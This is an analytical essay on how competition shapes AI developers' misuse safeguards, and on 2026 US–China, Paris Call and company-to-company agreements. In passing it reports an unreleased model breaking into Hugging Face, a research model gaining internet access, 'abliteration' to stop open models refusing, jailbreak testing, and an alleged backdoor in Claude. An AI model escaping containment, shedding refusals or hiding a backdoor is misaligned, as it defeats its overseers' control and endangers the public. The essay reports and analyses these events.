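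The 2026 policy contains two promises to delay development if necessary. One applies when Anthropic has a clear lead, and the other when all its close rivals have strong safety measures. Neither applies when Anthropic is level with a rival that lacks strong safety measures, which is when competitive pressure is likely to be hardest to resist. In April 2026 the company clarified that it remained free to pause in any circumstances, but it did not promise to do so.

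OpenAI made its requirements conditional ten months before Anthropic did. It uses its Preparedness Framework to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. When it updated the framework in April 2025, it wrote that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It said it would first confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment and check that it did not meaningfully increase the chance of severe harm. Google's February 2025 framework also made the company's use of its safety measures depend partly on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

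Such clauses are defensible because one company's strict safeguards prevent little harm once criminals can get the same help elsewhere. But a company that only wanted the freedom to copy a careless rival would write much the same clause. OpenAI's promise to announce any adjustment is the most useful part of its clause, because it would let outsiders check the company's reasoning.

### Late and missing safety reports

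Developers usually publish a safety report, often called a system card or model card, when they release an important model. In 2025, when new models were appearing every few weeks, several developers published these reports late or not at all. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March and published a report about three weeks later. Google described the first release as experimental and said that it had already tested the model. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a report, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI launched Grok 4 in July and published its report in August.

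Hurry is an obvious explanation for the late reports, but a late report does not mean that the safeguards are weak. OpenAI, Google and xAI had all missed or delayed a report, yet in FAR.AI's tests a year later, the newer models from xAI and Google were much easier to jailbreak than OpenAI's. Late reports mainly make it harder for customers and governments to tell a careful company from a careless one in the first weeks after a launch.

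Developers have more often published no safety report than published one late. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026), a column about China's AI industry, cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026. Developers published a safety report with only 3.6% of them, or about 31. The figure probably makes the industry look worse than it is, since many releases are small models that could do little harm.

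### Restricted releases and misuse filters

In April 2026 Anthropic declined to sell its best model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because of the model's hacking ability. It gave the model only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar.

Anthropic may also have had commercial motives. A model too dangerous to sell attracts a lot of publicity, and serving a small group of partners takes less computing power than serving the general public. Anthropic also risked relatively little business by restricting Mythos Preview, which was ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at hacking, because customers could not immediately buy an equally good model from a rival. The case shows that a company with a lead may use some of it for safety, but it is much weaker evidence of what a company without a lead would do.

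Fable 5, which Anthropic began selling to the public in June, is a better test of competitive pressure because customers could easily choose another company's model. Anthropic accepted broad filters that annoyed many honest users so that it could avoid a late launch. Competition is one likely reason it didn't want to delay.

A company in a competitive market seems able to afford misuse filters. Anthropic wrote in February that it had introduced its stricter safeguards, which mainly concern chemical and biological weapons, "unilaterally and at reasonable costs".

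In FAR.AI's results, Anthropic and OpenAI also did far better than xAI and Google while competing in the same market, so competition alone can't easily explain weak safeguards. The differences must come at least partly from the companies' own priorities, skills and customers. Competition could still have lowered the standard at all four, but nobody knows what they would have done without rivals.

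On 30 November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the aim is for safety and security measures to keep up with development. If the pause lasts, it will be the clearest case so far of a developer putting misuse safeguards ahead of sales. How much revenue Anthropic loses depends on whether it has a new model ready to sell, and it can still earn money from the models it has already released.

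### Pauses over escape and theft

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 followed failures in its own research. On 18 August, it announced that it had paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and had put its largest training run on hold. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons: an unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, and early evidence suggested that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. At that level, OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development as well as before release.

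Criminals could misuse a model with Astra's hacking ability, so the pause was somewhat relevant to misuse. But the work OpenAI announced was mostly about controlling its own models. The company planned to secure its research systems, monitor models' written reasoning more widely and do more research on alignment. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) also describes a shift of resources towards safety.

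The August pause is weak evidence of restraint, because it followed a serious public failure. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Still, a company that cared only about speed could have fixed the flaw and continued training.

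OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. The company's *Managing frontier AI risk* gives this account, and treats the containment of research models separately from misuse by customers. OpenAI says the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The company has not quantified that disadvantage, and by November a version of Astra was in use.

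Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei wrote that the company needed the time mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the decision. He could extend the delay if progress by January is not good enough (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

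Most of this is about control, but protecting a model from theft also limits misuse, because a thief could run it without most of its safeguards.

Others have suggested less flattering explanations for the pause. One reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one group of models and needed its computers for the next stage anyway. Another noted that safety problems had slowed OpenAI by about as much, which would make the delay less of a disadvantage for Anthropic. There were also rumours that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption, but the company has not confirmed them and some experts think they are exaggerated. Inventing a delay would be risky, because employees could expose it and the company had just sold shares to the public.

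Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial", since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the gap is three months, six weeks is nearly half of it. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, looked instead at when dangerous capabilities would arrive. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he estimates that the delay postpones them by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks his group's model slightly underestimates the effect.

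The estimate is so much smaller than six weeks because Anthropic has not stopped its other research. Its staff can keep improving methods and training data during the delay, and use the improvements when pretraining begins. Delaying a product can therefore reduce a company's sales without making the world much safer. For the same reason, Anthropic may lose less than six weeks of its technical lead.

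Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. Lifland expects the wait to matter more if the company continues the practice. It would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. The wait is meant to slow AI's self-improvement, so it would affect misuse only indirectly.

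### Chinese developers

Chinese companies compete with each other as well as with American ones, and many release their model weights for free. Several have recently become more careful. Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Zhipu did security reviews before releasing the weights of GLM 5.3 in stages. Alibaba added safeguards to its latest flagship and kept the more powerful version closed. Thorbecke welcomes these steps but does not say in the column how well any of them work.

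Moonshot's decision is the most relevant to preventing misuse, because restoring a missing ability is harder than removing a filter. The company also gave up something customers value, since a model that is worse at hacking may be worse at finding flaws in their own software. Alibaba's decision is harder to interpret, because keeping its best model closed prevents unsupervised use but also lets the company charge for access.

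A staged release gives Zhipu time to notice problems before it publishes everything. But the company's record is mixed, since Anthropic had accused Zhipu staff of trying to copy Fable's hacking abilities.

The Chinese company DeepSeek commissioned an outside group to assess whether V4 Pro could escape human control. That assessment provides little evidence about misuse, and FAR.AI had already found the model's safeguards very easy to get past. Tencent's 81-page report on its Hy4 model included independent tests of frontier risks, a first for a major Chinese AI company.

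Some of the pressure on Chinese companies comes from their government. Officials have announced plans for a law covering AI from development to use, and companies that expect strict rules have a reason to prepare for them. Foreign customers may add pressure too, because a company that wants to sell to banks or governments abroad has to answer questions about safety. It is too early to tell which pressure matters more.

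### What companies spend and how outsiders rate them

Frontier developers do not publish how much they spend on preventing misuse. Without several years of figures, nobody can directly test whether spending falls as competition increases.

Developers do release some information about how they staff this work. In November, Amodei said that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Many came from the teams that build its models, so the move probably slowed the company's model development somewhat. But he did not say how many people would work on misuse, or what share of the company they made up.

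OpenAI disclosed a more precise figure in August, when it said that its new system for monitoring its most capable training runs adds about 20% to the computing required. The system checks every token, or piece of text, that a model processes during those runs, and aims to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. The added share is about 20 times what Anthropic's misuse filters appear to need, but OpenAI's system mainly watches for dangerous behaviour by its own models rather than for misuse. It shows that a leading company will accept a large increase in computing for safety after a serious enough scare.

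Promises about spending are hard to check. In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured to research on controlling very advanced AI. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team responsible for this research never received anything close to that share. The promise did not cover misuse safeguards, but the same thing could happen to one that did.

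Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every job on their computers, sort the jobs by purpose and publish the totals after an independent audit. One category would be filters that check for misuse. Their example gives this category 4% of a company's computing, a figure they invented to illustrate the format.

Such disclosures would make companies much easier to compare, as long as readers did not assume that a larger share meant better protection. A company with more efficient filters could protect people better with a smaller share. The figures would also leave out investigators and identity checks.

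In its independent ratings of July 2025, the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic a C+ for overall safety, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, xAI and Meta a D, and Zhipu and DeepSeek an F. The ratings covered governance and information sharing as well as protection against harm, so a secretive company could score badly even if its filters were good. They also predate most of the decisions described here. Like FAR.AI's later tests, they placed Anthropic and OpenAI ahead of the other American companies.

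### Pressures towards stronger safeguards

Amodei argues that competition can improve safety, and calls this a "Race to the Top". When new employees join Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Anthropic notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its own in 2023, and that some companies later added filters against biological weapons.

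The order of events fits Amodei's theory, but governments and researchers were also asking for such frameworks in 2023. His account of recruitment comes from the company that benefits most from it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that some applicants praise Anthropic's safety work just because they want the job. He also objects that a company has to stay near the front to lead by example, which speeds up the race. Amodei admits this tension.

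It is even less clear that customers pay for safeguards against misuse. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue for its mission, which it would not have needed to do if safety always attracted customers.

Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement of the November delay, Nolan reports. Investors may have valued the company's caution, expected the delay to cost little, or reacted to the rumours about encryption. The shares had been trading for less than two weeks, so one morning's price is very weak evidence that safety helps a company commercially.

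Anthropic's reputation for safety also makes it easy to criticise. On 18 November, the day before the company's shares began trading, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called it "not a safe AI company". The signatories accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to a November report by The Next Web. The organisers also cited the company's decision to drop its unilateral pause commitments. The statement had more than 1,000 signatures within a week, and signatories ranged from safety researchers to supporters of faster AI development. More than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day trading began.

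Amodei announced the training delay 12 days after the statement. Public criticism may have influenced the decision or its timing, but he had already called for a slowdown in September. The critics were mainly worried about self-improving AI, so their pressure does not necessarily lead to better filters against fraud or hacking.

Legal liability should work more directly, because it makes companies pay for harm to other people. Amodei wants to keep existing liability law and opposes letting companies escape it just by complying with AI regulations. He and Mowshowitz both think liability is not enough alone. A company with strong safeguards has a commercial reason to support liability, since lawsuits would probably hurt its careless rivals more. But under fault-based liability, victims must prove both which model the criminal used and that its developer was careless.

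Regulators have made companies more open about safety, but have so far done less to make them keep their promises. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A developer can still weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. New York and the European Union also require published frameworks.

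Governments can have a much larger effect by threatening a company's sales than by imposing a $1 million fine. The US order that took Fable 5 off the market in June 2026 probably cost Anthropic far more than that. A company that expects such orders has a strong reason to find weaknesses in its models before a rival or a researcher does. It also has a reason to keep quiet about those it finds, unless the law protects companies that report them.

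## Agreements between rival states and rival companies

Governments and companies can show that they take a shared danger seriously by accepting burdensome duties and letting others check whether they comply. The agreements that rivals made in 2026 mostly commit them to further talks.

### The American and Chinese talks

American and Chinese officials held their first formal dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the Chinese side saw it, like earlier climate talks, as a way to steady the whole relationship, while the Americans wanted a specialised channel for managing security risks. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel did not continue after the US administration changed. In July 2026 the Lima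 statement was still the two countries' only concrete understanding on AI, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

Trump and Xi agreed to restart the talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026. American media reported that misuse of open-source tools by non-state actors was one of three AI topics planned for the summit, though The Wire China notes that nobody had officially confirmed this. The Chinese announcement, reported in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), mentioned only promoting AI's development and improving its governance.

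The agreement came in September, during Xi's state visit to Washington. The two governments set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official versions, which are almost identical except for the name of the technology. The White House said both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese government's version uses "AI" throughout.

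Neither version defines an incident, and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it is also unclear what the two sides would have to tell each other. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that American negotiators had proposed alerts before the summit for AI incidents that threaten national security. That threshold would probably include an AI-assisted attack on a power grid but exclude nearly all fraud and propaganda. Each government would still decide whether an incident qualified, and outsiders would have no way of knowing if it withheld a warning. There is no public sign so far that either side has used the channel.

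Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted the technology to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Thorbecke reported in December that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details. China's account repeated the general principle that AI should always remain under human control. Voice of America found no mention of the military agreement in any written statement after the talks.

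If Bessent described it correctly, this understanding goes much further than the Lima statement, which covers only nuclear weapons. But Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how it would work. An officer is "involved" whether they approve a plan in advance or pick every target, and a foreign government could hardly tell which from the results of a strike. The understanding also applies only to armed forces, so it would do nothing about criminals or terrorists.

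### The Paris Call

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security deals with misuse more directly. President Emmanuel Macron of France brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, in Paris and by video, to agree on it on 9 November 2026. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six governments and ten companies as signatories that day. The list in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next morning, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, for a total of nine governments, and omits the Japanese developer Sakana AI, leaving nine companies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral are on both lists.

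The signatories promise to build a common framework for testing frontier models, focusing particularly on misuse for hacking and CBRN weapons. They will publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format so that people can compare them. Developers also promise to be able to shut down models under their control and to support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". That wording gives each developer wide discretion over when outsiders may test its models.

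Signatories also commit to safety standards that their own national authorities set or recognise, so a company in a country with weak standards has promised very little. The text sets no deadlines or common risk limits and creates no body to check compliance. The drafters added "verification" to the list of urgent matters after the first version but did not say who would verify what. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks the declaration lacks enforcement power, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

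Stanciuc reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, although Bessent took part in the discussion. xAI and the Chinese developers are not on the lists of signatories either. Of the four American developers that FAR.AI compared, the Paris Call therefore covers only the two with the strongest safeguards.

In one somewhat new clause, developers acknowledge the risk from "abliteration", a technique that alters an open-weight model so that it stops refusing requests. Mistral releases open-weight models and Hugging Face distributes them, so both companies have a commercial reason to play down this risk. But they have promised only to recognise the problem and the importance of addressing it, and a month is too short to expect results.

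### Chinese, UN and British plans

China founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), headquartered in Shanghai, through an agreement that 29 countries signed on 16 July 2026. The founders include Russia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Indonesia, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) describes the agreement as a treaty, which the Paris Call is not. WAICO's stated aims are to promote cooperation and make AI beneficial, safe and fair. These are very broad and do not specify which requests a developer's model should refuse. No results are known yet.

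Xi presented WAICO mainly as a way to meet the needs of the Global South. In Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomes it on similar grounds, saying that a handful of countries or companies cannot govern AI. This is a reasonable case for wider membership, because small countries also suffer from AI-assisted fraud and hacking and have almost no say over the safeguards of the models that criminals use. But WAICO cannot bind American companies, so it can do little about the safeguards on Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini.

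Guterres has a more ambitious plan for the UN. Al Jazeera reported on 23 November that he wanted countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. Countries can already discuss it through the General Assembly's scientific panel and global dialogue. Zheng Lefeng, a Chinese contributor to an essay collection from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, wants the UN to add misuse by non-state actors to that work explicitly and to spell out what each state must do to prevent it. The Security Council set a precedent in 2004 with Resolution 1540, which obliged every state to keep weapons of mass destruction away from non-state actors.

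Britain prefers the G20, a group of large economies that includes both the United States and China. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026) reports that Britain's wish to take AI standards to the G20 in 2027 was already public on the day of the Paris meeting. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham's office named the plan the "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

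The plan's big advantage is that the G20 includes both the United States and China, which build most of the leading models. No agreement on misuse can work well without them. But the G20 decides by consensus, and Stan reports that the United States has asked it not to govern AI. Britain would also be asking for China's cooperation only weeks after the NCSC's public accusation.

Some governments are also selective about which calls they join. On 21 September, leaders from more than 20 countries called for stronger human supervision of the most advanced AI systems. France did not sign, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. Yet seven weeks later it hosted the Paris Call, which cites the September appeal as part of its groundwork.

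### What each side fears

Trump has said that beating China is what matters most in the AI race. American officials who hold this view have reason to be wary of talks, because a common rule could slow American companies while Chinese ones quietly ignored it, and the United States would lose its lead. Kratsios, the president's science adviser, welcomed the September dialogue but wrote that it must not "drift toward global governance".

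American officials may also worry that China will use safety talks to get export controls lifted. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai gives them some grounds for this. It cites Reuters as reporting that the two countries' trade negotiators now coordinate most of the work on AI, and it predicts that the dialogue will lean towards trade questions, including export controls. It helps that the trade teams meet often, but progress against misuse could become something to bargain with.

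Chinese officials, conversely, fear that Washington will use "security" to justify holding China back. Xiao Qian (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, points out that Washington asks to discuss shared risks while it expands sanctions and export controls. Bessent, for example, raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese AI companies after Moonshot released Kimi K3, yet in September he worked to set up the incident channel. According to Asia Times (2026), some Chinese commentators go further and attribute the American interest in talks to fear that China is getting ahead.

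Xiao also criticises Beijing, which asks for technical talks free of politics but has not published an agenda for them, leaving the Americans to propose most of the topics. China also restricts American AI on security grounds. Alibaba banned employees from using Claude after China's national database of software flaws listed an alleged backdoor in the model.

Neither fear is unreasonable, and each side's precautions tend to confirm the other's suspicions. According to People's Daily's *Xi-Trump summit provides new strategic guidance for China-U.S. ties* (2026), Xi's answer was that the two countries compete in AI but have even more reasons to cooperate. This may well be true of misuse, but it is much less convincing about the speed of AI development, where one country's gain can be the other's loss.

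### Cooperation limited to non-state misuse

Several scholars in both countries therefore want to start by cooperating against misuse by criminals and terrorists, without trying to limit the race. One of them, quoted in AI Safety in China, calls a sweeping agreement unrealistic and recommends cooperating in narrow areas where both sides clearly share the risk. The fullest set of proposals is in Kyle Chan's *AI risks from non-state actors*, the lead essay in the Brookings collection. It came out of unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts that Brookings and Tsinghua University have organised since 2019.

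Cooperation of this kind needs less trust because governments gain less by cheating. If two countries agreed to limit the computing they use to train models, one that secretly broke the limit could gain a lead over the other. But a government that neglects its part of an agreement to stop terrorists from making a pathogen endangers its own population, so it would have good reason to do most of the work even without the agreement. Zheng similarly describes the aim as restricting third parties without constraining either country's own development.

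Compliance with an agreement on safeguards is also easier to check than compliance with a limit on training. FAR.AI found the weaknesses in DeepSeek's and xAI's models by sending them requests, without entering a data centre. An inspector verifying a limit on training would need to know what a company's computers were doing, and might learn the company's methods in the process. Michael O'Hanlon, an American contributor to the Brookings collection, adds that computers and biological laboratories lack the large, distinctive buildings that make nuclear programmes relatively easy to spot.

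The four most practical proposals differ a good deal in what they would give away.

**Shared threat indicators** are details that help another investigator recognise the same misuser, such as server addresses, payment accounts or typical requests. Chan suggests that the two countries exchange even a limited set of these, because patterns that cross borders are hard to see from one country. The two have cooperated to a limited degree before, on terrorism, cybercrime and drugs.

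Sharing indicators of misuse can easily backfire. If American investigators describe a hacking group's servers to Chinese officials and the group turns out to work for the Chinese state, it will move to new servers. Examples of successful jailbreaks would help a rival's hackers. Chinese police could use names shared in reports of "misuse" to find people whose only offence was spreading a political rumour. An exchange would be safest if it covered only acts that are crimes in both countries and left out working attack methods. Romance scams and fake investments would be a good place to start, because the scammers' phone numbers and bank accounts reveal almost nothing about either side's AI.

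**Common tests.** Common guidelines on hacking, chemistry and biology would make it harder for people to misuse models by switching to the country with laxer safeguards, which Chan calls "safety arbitrage". Common tests would show whether developers follow the guidelines. The two sides could exchange the method and overall results without sharing the prompts. Reporting that a model gave dangerous help in 3% of 500 attempts reveals very little, but attackers could reuse the 500 prompts directly. A detailed biology test can also show a novice which steps matter most. Attackers could use even an overall score to choose which model to try, so it would make sense to give the developer time to fix the problem before publication.

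**Crisis channels.** Chan imagines a group that attacks one country and makes the attack look like the work of its rival. A quick call could keep the victim from retaliating against the wrong government. Xiao sees a similar danger if an AI system malfunctions and the other side mistakes this for an attack. He proposes starting with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies. The contacts would only have to disclose that something has happened and what their government knows about it, so the risk to secrets is small. But a government that is responsible for an attack can lie about it, and a channel limits the consequences of misuse much more than it prevents misuse.

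**DNA synthesis screening.** Someone who wants to build a virus usually has to order pieces of DNA from a supplier. The supplier can compare the order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. O'Hanlon recommends screening the people who seek access to the most advanced synthesis tools. Screening protects against users of any AI model, including an open-weight one with its safeguards removed. It also requires very little trust between countries, because each can have its own suppliers screen orders and test them by placing disguised ones. The screening lists need some protection, since they show which sequences worry experts most. Like other safeguards, screening can be bypassed where it is weakest. A refused buyer can look for a supplier abroad that does not screen, or get a machine that makes DNA in the laboratory. A common standard would help with suppliers that do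 not screen, but not with these machines.

Some proposals sound equally narrow but need much more trust. Xiao lists protected categories of infrastructure and "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled hacking among the measures against non-state misuse. Terrorists would ignore such lists, so the lists would mainly affect the two governments' own hackers. A detailed list of the systems a country most wants to protect could also serve as a list of targets. A government that receives a warning about a newly found software flaw could likewise use the flaw for spying.

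The scholars disagree about the order of steps. Zheng wants Washington and Beijing to agree on red lines and then promote them to other countries. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* proposes postponing red lines and limits on releasing models until smaller steps have rebuilt some trust, and keeping export controls out of the same talks. The record supports starting with smaller steps, since the governments have announced a channel but have not managed to define an incident. Qi Haotian, another Chinese contributor to Chan's collection, also supports gradual steps, provided they do not deny poorer countries the use of AI.

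O'Hanlon supports these measures but doubts they will be enough. He expects them to work only if the major powers act with a shared purpose instead of using the same technologies against each other. His objection applies most strongly to hacking, where both governments employ people to do what they would be asking criminals to stop doing. It is weaker for DNA screening, which protects a country to some extent even if its rival does nothing. Zheng doubts that two countries can contain the misuse of AI by themselves, because it spreads so easily.

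### Warnings between companies

Rival companies already cooperate more than rival governments do. One company warns another by sending details of an account or a method, and the recipient searches its own records for matches. OpenAI's tip about the campaign in Kenya was one such warning. These warnings are especially useful against people who spread their work over several models. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an agreement to share information about threats, weaknesses and worrying capabilities.

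Competition law makes companies cautious about going further. It forbids competitors to agree on prices, on output or, in many cases, on whom to serve. Warning each other that an account belongs to a scam gang involves no such agreement if each company then decides for itself what to do. But jointly refusing a customer could look like a boycott, and jointly delaying new models could look like limiting output, even if the purpose is safety. Information about the abilities of unreleased models is also sensitive, because rivals could use it to time their own launches.

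American law gives companies some antitrust protection when they share information about threats. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission stated in 2014 that properly designed exchanges of cyber threat information were unlikely to break antitrust law. In 2015 Congress went further and exempted such exchanges in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act. The exemption was written for attacks on computer systems. It might cover a jailbreak, as a way of defeating a security control, but probably would not cover a suspicious biology project or a propaganda campaign. Congress also let the act lapse for several weeks in autumn 2025 before extending it for a short time, so companies could not rely on it.

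A clearer exemption could cover warnings about all serious misuse and exclude prices, launch dates and joint decisions about customers. Without the exclusions, large developers could use safety meetings to divide up the market or keep smaller rivals out. The signatories of the Paris Call only recognised the value of sharing information on serious incidents, including between AI companies, and of exploring "whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

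The law is only part of the difficulty. A company that tells its rivals about a successful jailbreak also admits a weakness, which is awkward after what happened to Fable 5. Privacy rules limit what a developer may share about its customers.

Sharing with Chinese companies is harder still. Anthropic uses much the same signals, such as linked accounts and reseller networks, to find both hackers and rivals who copy its models. Explaining those signals to Alibaba or Moonshot could teach them how to avoid detection. Anthropic could send them a scam gang's phone numbers without that risk.
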